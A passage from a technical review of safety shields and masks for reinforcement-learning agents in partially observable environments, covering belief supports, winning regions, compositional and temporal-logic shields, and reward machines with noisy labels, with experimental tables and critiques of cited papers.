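To apply these state-based definitions to a rule about the history, such as "nobody gets two snacks", a designer can take the product of the POMDP and the rule's monitor. The product is a larger POMDP whose states are the pairs (s, q) of environment state and monitor state that a monitor with a model of the environment tracks. A support is then a set of these pairs, and AVOID contains every pair in which the monitor has reached its error state.

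Suppose the mask's camera failed while the robot served either Ana or Ben. A used plate now stands in front of whoever got the snack. The robot can look at the plates, fetch a hot snack, serve Ana, or serve Ben. The rule is that nobody gets two snacks and the robot must serve a hot snack in the step after fetching it.

The environment state records the plates and the gripper, and the monitor state records who has had a snack. At the start, the support contains two pairs:

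- gripper empty, used plate at Ana's place; only Ana served
- gripper empty, used plate at Ben's place; only Ben served

A mask with full information would permit "look" when the gripper is empty, "fetch" when it is empty and someone still has no snack, and serving a guest when the gripper is full and that guest has not had a snack. The robot would always have a permitted action. The table compares the conservative mask with a shield when the robot knows only the support.

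| Support | Conservative mask permits | Shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper empty, one guest served, unclear which | look, fetch | look |
| Gripper full, one guest served, unclear which | nothing | does not arise |
| Gripper empty, one guest served, known which | look, fetch | look, fetch |
| Gripper full, one guest served, known which | serve the other guest | serve the other guest |
| Gripper empty, both served | look | look |

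The mask permits "fetch" at the start because its formula is true in both pairs. The robot then holds a hot snack and is stuck. Serving Ana would break the rule in the first pair, serving Ben would break it in the second, and any other action would leave the snack unserved.

A program finds the winning region for the AVOID part by starting with all supports that contain no error state. It removes each support in which every action could lead to an error or to a support it has already removed, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the example, it removes the support in the second row. "Fetch" then becomes unsafe at the start, but "look" leads to the third row, so the start stays in the region. The shield therefore makes the robot look before it fetches. Looking also reveals the monitor's state, because the pairs link the plates to the history.

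The same argument rules out deadlocks in general. Suppose a policy wins from B and its next action is a. Every support that a could lead to is also winning, because the rest of the policy wins from there. A shield based on the largest winning region therefore permits a. For a smaller region, Junges and colleagues require each support to have at least one action that is certain to stay inside the region. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies fully observed environments, calls a shield realizable if an agent that has obeyed it so far can always continue to do so.

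Adding the REACH part can change whether the start is winning. Suppose someone has cleared away the plates, so looking reveals nothing. The robot can still keep the rule by looking forever, so the start is winning for AVOID alone. But if REACH requires that both guests get a snack, the start is not winning, because no policy can serve the second guest without risking a violation.

Even from a winning start, a shield cannot force the agent to make progress. A robot that has found out who was served could keep looking at the plates and never fetch anything. Junges and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is fair, meaning that it takes every permitted action infinitely often in any support it visits infinitely often. An agent that always gives each permitted action some minimum probability is fair and reaches REACH with probability 1. The AVOID guarantee holds without this assumption.

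### The cost of looking ahead

A POMDP with |S| states has up to 2^|S| − 1 belief supports, and adding a monitor with |Q| states raises the exponent to |S| × |Q|. Deciding whether a support is winning is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

Junges and colleagues compared two ways of computing winning regions on 12 test problems, with a limit of 15 minutes each. The direct way, which analyses the graph of all supports in a compressed form, solved three. Their own algorithm solved all 12, taking at most 753 seconds, on a problem with 816 states and about 8 × 10²⁵ supports. It uses a constraint solver to search for simple policies that reach the goal or a support already known to be winning, and each policy it finds adds supports to the region. The algorithm may miss some winning supports, which can make the shield too strict but not unsafe.

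The direct way also has a flaw when the specification includes REACH. *Revelations* (2024) gives an example in which the agent seems almost sure to reach a particular support in the graph of supports, but may not reach it in the POMDP. In another example, a robot waits for a beep from a beacon. Each second, a working beacon beeps with probability 1/4, breaks silently and permanently with probability 1/2, and otherwise does nothing. After a silent second, the support is {working, broken}, and a beep remains possible after any number of silent seconds. In the graph of supports, a beep therefore seems certain to come eventually. Its actual probability is 1/3, because each silent second makes it more likely that the beacon has broken.

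Junges and colleagues treat the two problems as equivalent, which this example contradicts. Their constraint-based algorithm avoids the error because it requires a path to the goal from every state in the support, and a state with a broken beacon has none. The error does not affect rules that only forbid something, since the support contains every state the environment could be in.

### Learning with a shield

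*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022; AAAI 2023) combined these shields with deep reinforcement learning. A program computes the shield before training. During training, a state estimator updates the support after each step, and the agent chooses among the actions the shield permits.

The designer must supply the graph of the POMDP but not its probabilities or rewards. For a reach-avoid rule, the graph must contain exactly the transitions that can occur. A missing transition could let the agent enter AVOID without warning, and the shield may rely on an extra one as a route to the goal when no such route exists. If the rule only has an AVOID part, extra transitions are harmless, as they are for a mask with a model. One sentence in the paper reverses this condition, but the paper's formal definition correctly requires the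 model to include every real transition.

Carr and colleagues warn that a shield for AVOID alone may block every action. Their definition allows this because it lets a shield block safe actions too. But a shield that permits every action certain to keep the agent in the region always leaves at least one action available. The better reason to include REACH is that it keeps the agent out of dead ends, where it is safe but can never complete its task.

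They tested the method in six simulated grid worlds:

| Domain | Task | What the agent cannot fully observe | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | deliver a valuable rock and collect no dangerous one | which rocks are dangerous | 331 | 19 s |
| Refuel | cross the grid without a collision or an empty battery | its position and battery level | 270 | 6 s |
| Evade | reach the exit before a faster robot catches it | the robot, when it is out of view | 4,232 | 142 s |
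| Avoid | reach the goal while keeping away from patrols | where the patrols are | 5,976 | 167 s |
| Intercept | meet a robot before it leaves the grid | the robot, when it is out of view | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Obstacle | get through a maze of traps | its own position | 37 | 2 s |

The study covered five learning algorithms: DQN, DDQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE. The next table gives the number of rule violations for REINFORCE over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six domains. An episode can contain at most one violation.

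| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The zero violation counts follow from the theorems, since each shield came from a correct model of its simulator. They confirm that the software works, but they do not show how a shield performs when the model is wrong. The last two rows show that an agent can learn to imitate much of what the shield does, especially if the shield is removed gradually, though five violations would still be too many for a strict rule.

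The shield also helped agents learn. In Obstacle, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield but reached the exit after about 47 steps on average with one. Such successes help an agent learn when rewards are rare. In Evade, the shield raised the share of random runs that reached the exit only from about 1% to 8%. It made little difference to learning there because it seldom blocked an action and the collisions it prevented were unlikely anyway.

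Extra information did not substitute for a shield. In one Obstacle test, an unshielded agent received the observation, the belief support and the list of actions a shield would permit. It performed far worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

A shield can also lower the reward. In Refuel, the shielded agent turns back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of fuel, so it may need several attempts to reach the goal. When episodes were very short, an unshielded agent earned more by continuing despite the risk of running out.

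### Splitting the shield into parts

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide a large POMDP into submodels and compute a shield for each. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the states into groups that together cover the whole model, such as the four quadrants of a grid.
2. Add to each group the states the agent can enter in one step from it. The submodel treats these border states as final, since a neighbouring submodel covers what happens there.
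3. Give each submodel its own reach-avoid rule. It takes over every AVOID state it contains. If it doesn't contain the goal, its border states towards the goal become its REACH states.
4. Compute the local shields, in parallel if possible. At run time, divide the support among the submodels and permit only the actions that all the local shields permit.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) had already used winning regions computed for separate parts of a model. It applied them to a planner that chooses actions by simulating possible futures, removing unsafe actions either before or during the simulation.

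The table shows some of the computing times for the 2025 method, with a time limit of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Domain and grid size | States in the full model | Single shield | Composed shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
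| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |
| Evade, 16 × 16 | not available | timed out | 9,601 s |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu claim that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, but their state counts do not support this. The largest model with a known size has 49,235 states, less than five times as many as the largest one for which computing a single shield finished in time. Their method is still roughly four to eleven times faster on the three middle-sized problems that both methods solved.

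Agents with composed shields never broke the rule. During training, 75% of their runs succeeded, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents without one. After training, agents with either kind of shield succeeded in 95% of runs, and unshielded agents in 40%. The violation counts for unshielded agents are probably not an independent measurement, because they are identical to those from the 2022 study even though the new study used four domains instead of six.

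The paper's theorem guarantees that no permitted sequence of actions enters AVOID, but not that the agent always has a permitted action. Suppose the agent could be in either of two cells, one in the left quadrant where only a step left is safe, and one in the right quadrant where only a step right is safe. Each local shield permits a different action, so the composed shield permits none. A single shield would have excluded this support from its winning region and blocked the action that led to it. Calculating the local shields separately can lose the links between possibilities that prevent such deadlocks, so a designer would have to run a separate test for empty action lists.

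### Shields for temporal rules

The shields of 2020, 2022 and 2025 all use rules about states, such as "do not enter a trap". Taking the product of the model with a monitor extends them to rules about the past without changing the theory, but it makes the problem larger. Combining the party monitor's 256 states with the 37 states of the smallest Obstacle maze would give up to 9,472 pairs, almost as many states as the largest model for which the 2025 study could compute a single shield. Many of these pairs may be unreachable, and a rule with a two-state monitor would only double the number of states.

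*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) uses a product of a POMDP and the automaton of an LTL formula, and looks for winning supports over pairs of POMDP and automaton states. It also uses beliefs whose full support is not winning. Suppose the party robot is already holding a hot snack, and its belief assigns 90% probability to Ana being the guest served earlier. The pairs in which Ana was served form a winning support, since serving Ben is safe in all of them. A policy for that support therefore keeps the rule with probability at least 0.9. The method turns this lower bound into a reward, which encourages the agent to satisfy the formula but does not block actions.

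*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) studies several agents that cannot communicate. The designer writes the safety rule as a process, for example "the next state must be in this set, and the one after that in another". Each agent's shield tracks the possible pairs of a set of environment states and a stage of the process. In one example, two agents that observe nothing still reach their targets safely because the process prescribes a safe sequence of moves.

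The construction checks that the next state is safe but does not compute a winning region, so the shield can reach a point where it has no action to allow. Yang and Yoshida measured how often this happened when agents moved at random on small grids with obstacles. "View" is the distance an agent can see.

| Agents, grid and view | Collisions without a shield | Collisions with a shield | Runs in which the shield had no safe action |
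|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 4 × 4, view 0 | 72.7% | 0% | 32.5% |
| 2 agents, 4 × 4, view 1 | 72.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 agents, 4 × 4, view 1 | 96.9% | 0% | 41.4% |
| 3 agents, 4 × 4, view 2 | 96.9% | 0% | 2.2% |

Better observations removed most of the deadlocks. Looking ahead might have prevented some of the others, but the experiment did not test this. A stricter version of the shield never ran out of actions, but it often made agents stand still, and they reached all targets in at most 5.5% of runs.

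*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) extends shielding to POMDPs whose probabilities are known only within bounds.

### Rules about the belief

A temporal formula can also describe the belief itself. Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call such constraints "subjective" and write them in iLTL, a logic whose basic statements are inequalities about the belief. One of their formulas requires that, from some point on, either the probability of an unsafe set S₁ under the belief is always below 0.1, or that of a goal set S₂ is always above 0.8.

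This method also builds a product, but it first turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. It then adds an automaton that reads which inequalities the current belief satisfies, so the automaton's state is always known. In a product of the POMDP and a monitor, by contrast, the monitor reads the true facts, so its state can be as uncertain as they are.

The agent learns two values for each action, the expected reward and the highest probability of still satisfying the formula. It chooses among the actions for which this probability is 1. Occasional exploratory steps may use any action, so the agent can break the rule while it learns. Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic report no experiments. They describe the environment's probabilities as unknown, but their algorithm updates the belief with Bayes' rule, which requires those probabilities.

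Satisfying a rule about the belief is different from satisfying the rule itself. If the mask misses two handovers, each with an independent 40% chance that Ana was the guest, the belief that the robot was serving Ana never exceeds 50%. Yet the probability that she has had at least one snack is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A belief over pairs gives this figure, but an automaton that reads only whether each belief passed the threshold can't recover it.

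The iLTL formula above has a similar limitation. If the probability of S₁ were always 5%, the formula would hold, but the agent would still enter S₁ about once every 20 steps.

Even when certainty replaces a threshold, being certain that something once happened differs from having once been certain that it was happening. Suppose a log shows that the robot passed through a decontamination booth at either step 1 or step 2. It is then certain that the robot was once in the booth, but there is no step at which its presence there is certain. This difference is dangerous for rules with "not". A mask that permits a snack unless there was a step at which Ana was certainly served would permit one after every undetected handover. The conservative mask permits a snack only when it is certain that she was never served.

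Some requirements concern the belief itself, such as "do not cross the road until the probability that it is clear is at least 99%". A logic like iLTL is the natural choice for these. A rule about what the robot has actually done needs a monitor that reads the true facts, and the support or belief must include the uncertainty about the monitor's state.

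## How the agent learns when the state of the rule is uncertain

Masks and shields limit an agent's actions, but the agent still has to learn which permitted actions earn the most reward. Missing observations make this harder. Suppose the party robot is at its dock and could take a snack to Ana. The trip ends with a delivery if every step so far was observed and Ana has had nothing, but the conservative mask blocks the serving if an unobserved handover may have been to Ana. The robot's own state is the same in both histories, so the learning problem is not an MDP in that state.

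### What to add to the agent's input

The shortest addition is the list of actions the mask currently permits, which contains no information about later steps. At the dock, the mask forbids "serve" in both histories because no guest is in the robot's cell. The two lists are identical, so the robot can't use them to learn when the trip is worthwhile.

The possible-state set distinguishes the two histories, but it omits how likely each state is. After the missed handover, it contains both "not yet" and "served" for Ana, whether the chance that she was served is 2% or 90%. A robot that can ask Ana could use that probability to decide whether to ask.

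A belief over the monitor's states adds these probabilities but still omits how the monitor's state is linked to hidden parts of the environment. The joint belief described earlier retains this link.

The designer can also leave the rule out of the input and use a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next. The network can in principle retain anything from the history, including which guest sits at which table. But it has to learn from rewards which events matter, even though the formula already specifies them.

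| Added input | Size for the party monitor | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | one mark per action | what the mask will permit later |
| Possible-state set | 256 marks | how likely each state is |
| Belief over monitor states | 256 probabilities | links to the hidden environment |
| Joint belief | 256 probabilities per environment state | nothing, if the model is correct |
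| Recurrent memory | chosen by the designer | whatever the network has not learned to retain |

A list with one entry for each of the monitor's eight bits would be much shorter, but it would lose the links between guests, as Kleene evaluation does.

The mask can decide from the possible-state set while the agent plans with a belief. An error in the belief then leads to wasted trips but not to a second snack for anyone, and the mask doesn't need calibrated probabilities to enforce the rule.

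### Reward machines with uncertain labels

The closest experiments concern agents that follow a reward machine, a finite-state machine that takes true-or-false facts from a labelling function at each step and gives a reward that depends on its state. It works like a monitor that outputs rewards instead of verdicts. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, note that methods for learning such machines tend to assume noise-free detectors.

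Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. They prove that the resulting problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose states are pairs of an environment state and a machine state. They also prove that if the agent observes the full environment state, hiding the labels does not change the optimal behaviour, because the labels then follow from what it has observed. This second result does not apply to the party robot, because its state omits the guests' identities.

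They compare three ways to estimate the machine's state:

- The naive method takes the most likely label at each step as fact.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state and treats the uncertainty at each step as independent of earlier steps.
- Temporal dependency modelling trains a network to predict the probabilities of the machine's states from the whole history.

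For the second method, let b(u) be the probability of machine state u, and let m(σ) be the estimated probability that the current label is σ. The update is

b′(u) = Σ m(σ) · b(u′)

where the sum runs over all pairs (u′, σ) for which the machine moves from u′ to u on reading σ.

This update gives the wrong probabilities in an example where a mining robot must deliver gold to a depot. The robot digs in a cell that contains gold with probability 0.3, so after one dig the probability that the robot has gold is 0.3. After a second dig in the same cell, the update gives 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and after ten digs it gives 0.97. The correct value stays at 0.3, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell contained gold in the first place.

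The update also can't use later evidence about an earlier event. Suppose a hidden fact is either true throughout an episode or false throughout, with equal probability, and the machine changes state permanently if the fact is true. After one uninformative step, the probability of the changed state is 0.5. If the next observation reveals that the fact is false, this probability should fall to 0. But no transition leads out of the changed state, so the update can't lower its probability. A joint belief makes this correction, as it did when the gripper sensor showed that a handover had probably failed.

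### What the agents learned to do

Li and colleagues tested the three methods in four simulated environments, with eight runs for each learning curve. The environments were the mining task, a car that must fetch a package past a traffic light, a cleaning robot with three kitchen chores, and a robot car that must touch a pillar of a named colour. An agent with the true labels served as the upper bound. Another baseline had a memory but no reward machine, and in the three larger environments it was a recurrent version of the learning algorithm PPO.

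| Environment | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs up worthless pyrite and heads for the depot | digs repeatedly in the same cells | digs in several cells |
| Traffic light | reverses through the junction, even at red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | often stays outside | enters and does the chores |

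In the colour task, all three methods produced effective policies. Temporal dependency modelling performed almost as well as the agent with true labels in all four environments, while the memory-only agent made little progress in any of them.

The comparison with the memory-only agent is not quite even, because that agent learned from rewards without the labels used to train the estimators. For that training, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 episodes per environment, between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps in the three larger ones, and labelled them with the true facts and machine states. The machine's transitions for violations of a safety rule may be very rare in the training data, and Li and colleagues warn that the estimator may be inaccurate where some transitions are very rare.

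Like a restraining bolt, a reward machine changes only the reward and doesn't block actions as a mask does, so every agent could run red lights while learning. When the car crosses in reverse, its forward-facing camera can't see the light. The estimated chance of red is usually below 50%, so the naive method records no violation. A mask that used this estimate would permit the same crossing.

### Learning the reward machine as well

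An agent may have neither reliable labels nor the reward machine. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu et al., 2022) studies this case for facts that belong to fixed places, such as whether a cell contains an office. The algorithm updates the probability of each fact in each cell by Bayes' rule and treats a fact as true if its probability is at least 0.5. With a prior of 0.5 and a sensor that is right 80% of the time, one positive reading raises the probability to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.94 if the sensor's errors are independent.

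The algorithm searches for the smallest reward machine that agrees with the recorded labels and rewards. Such a machine may not exist if some labels are wrong. For example, if two cells both appear to contain an office but only one gives a reward, the same label sequence can lead to different rewards. The algorithm therefore restarts its search whenever its estimates of the facts change significantly.

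Verginis and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually finds an equivalent machine and a policy that accomplishes the task. The proof requires that episodes be long enough and that, after some finite time, the estimates be more likely right than wrong. They report that the algorithm converges faster than two standard learning algorithms and a version without belief updates. The method suits facts that the agent can check again, which it can't do for a handover that lasted one step.

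In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) account for noise during the search for a machine. Their program draws 10 possible label sequences from each noisy trace according to the estimated probabilities. These serve as completions, except that improbable ones rarely appear. A logic-based learner then looks for a simple machine that explains most of the weighted sequences. When the machine's belief at the end of episodes differs too much from the actual outcomes, the program learns a new machine. The agent receives the environment's observation and a belief over machine states, computed by independent updating.

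The method was tested on three tasks in a grid of offices and three with moving coloured balls. Sensor confidence, the probability that a detection is correct, was 100%, 90% or 80%. In the main tests, noise affected only the sensor for the first required event, except in one task where either of two events could come first and both of their sensors were noisy.

The agents performed nearly as well as those with a hand-written machine on almost every task. At 80% confidence, performance dropped on the hardest office task, which requires visiting four places in order, because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier method that does not account for noise performed well on five of the six tasks with perfect labels but got worse with noisy ones. Recurrent PPO failed to solve the office tasks reliably and learned more slowly, or not at all, on the others.

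At 80% confidence, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, worse with four, and very badly with five. Parac and colleagues attribute this to labelling errors, since a smaller share of successful episodes is labelled without error as sequences get longer. If a sensor has an independent 80% chance of registering each of five visits, it registers all five in only 33% of episodes.

These agents also learn prohibitions by violating them. In the coffee task, entering a forbidden location ends the episode with a reward of −1, and a random policy enters one more often than it succeeds. The program learns the machine partly from these failed episodes.

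### When repeated readings create false certainty

Parac and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's belief has the same flaw as the mining robot's. In their example, 2 of 108 cells contain a coffee machine, and a sensor detects the machines with 99% sensitivity and specificity. Because coffee machines are rare, a detection has only a 65% chance of being correct. If the agent stays in the same cell and receives the same label two more times, its belief that a machine is there rises to 88% and then 96%, although it has learned nothing new.

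They report that this had little practical effect, but another of their tests suggests that accumulating errors can matter. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine outperformed the hand-written one. With the hand-written machine, small probabilities that the task was finished added up over an episode and could end it too early.

The effect would be dangerous with a threshold mask. Suppose the mask permits alcohol once the probability that a guest has shown proof of age reaches 95%. Three images of the same blurred card could raise the estimate from 65% to above the threshold, and the mask would permit the drink. A conservative mask would not permit it, because the possible-state set still contains "no proof shown".

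### When looking is worth its cost

Sometimes the agent can restore a permission by taking a sensing action, as in the kitchen task. Each of the three chores needs doing with probability 2/3, and the robot can see which ones only after it opens the door. Opening the door carries a penalty of 0.05, as does each chore, and leaving a clean kitchen gives a reward of 1. If the robot leaves without looking, the kitchen is clean with probability 1/27, so the expected reward is about 0.04. If it opens the door and does the necessary chores, of which there are two on average, the expected reward is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85, ignoring the discount for later rewards.

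With independent updating, the robot often stayed outside because the method treats each step as a new one-in-three chance that a chore is done. After 10 steps, the belief that all three chores are done reaches 95%, so opening the door appears to waste 0.05.

A similar calculation applies to a mask. Let p be the probability that Ana has not had a snack, r the reward for serving her, and c the cost of asking, and suppose she answers truthfully. The conservative mask permits no snack until the robot has asked, so asking earns p · r − c on average, and the robot should ask if

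p > c / r

With r = 1 and c = 0.05, asking is worthwhile if p is above 5%. An agent that observes only the set of possible states does not have access to p, so it can learn only whether asking is worthwhile on average.

A threshold mask can remove the robot's reason to ask. If p is high enough for the mask to permit the serving, a robot that earns r for every delivery, allowed or not, does better by serving at once than by asking first. Under the conservative mask, the robot must get the information before it can earn r.

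One look can also restore a permission that the agent then uses many times. Laps in the boat race earn an average of half a point per move. If a deadlocked boat gives up 1 point to find out which checkpoint it entered last, it can earn that point back in about two moves.

The agent still has to discover this during training, because the reward arrives only after it has looked and then used the permission. Parac and colleagues speed up learning with an extra reward whenever the belief moves closer to the goal. This helps the agent learn to make progress, but it doesn't help it learn to look. A look can raise or lower the belief, and if the probabilities are correct, the average belief afterwards equals the belief before. The average extra reward for looking is therefore close to zero.

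An agent can also learn when to consult its detector, as in *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions Under Uncertain Event Detector* (Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara, 2023). According to Li and colleagues, that paper's method uses independent updating but updates the belief only at certain time intervals. Updating less often gives repeated readings less chance to inflate the belief, but it doesn't remove the false assumption of independence.

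### Learning a shield from catastrophes

When the designer has neither a rule nor a model, the agent can learn what to avoid only from mistakes. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, add a table to PPO. When action a proves catastrophic in state s, the program stores the pair (s, a) and blocks it from then on. Several agents can share one table, so that when one makes a mistake, the others don't repeat it.

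Each pair in the table comes from one catastrophe, because the method cannot prevent the first occurrence of a catastrophic pair. If agents share the table without delay, the total number of catastrophes is at most the number of catastrophic pairs. In a toy environment, the method produced fewer catastrophic actions and higher average reward than ordinary PPO and several other safe-learning methods.

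For a rule about the past, the table would have to include the monitor's state. Otherwise, after Ana received a second snack, the table would permanently block "serve" in that position, even for guests who have had nothing. Including the state makes the number of pairs very large. Ana has already had her snack in 128 of the party monitor's 256 states, and the table treats each of these states as a separate case. The robot could therefore serve Ana a forbidden snack up to 128 times in the same position before the table covered every case. A mask with the formula and complete observations would prevent the first forbidden snack.

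Shperberg and colleagues suggest using a learned classifier to generalise from past mistakes to similar situations, but the classifier could let the agent repeat a known mistake. They also describe a compressed table that never permits a stored mistake but sometimes blocks a safe action.

Shperberg and colleagues' method assumes a discrete environment, few enough catastrophic pairs to store in a table, and feedback that identifies the catastrophic action. The last assumption is hard to meet because the fatal action, which the table must contain, may come long before the accident, as with the car near the cliff. They suggest finding this action by running a simulator backwards or by expert investigation.

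Missing observations undermine this assumption too. If the camera missed Ana's first snack, the second looks like a permitted serving. The program then records no mistake and adds nothing to the table, so the robot can make the same mistake again.
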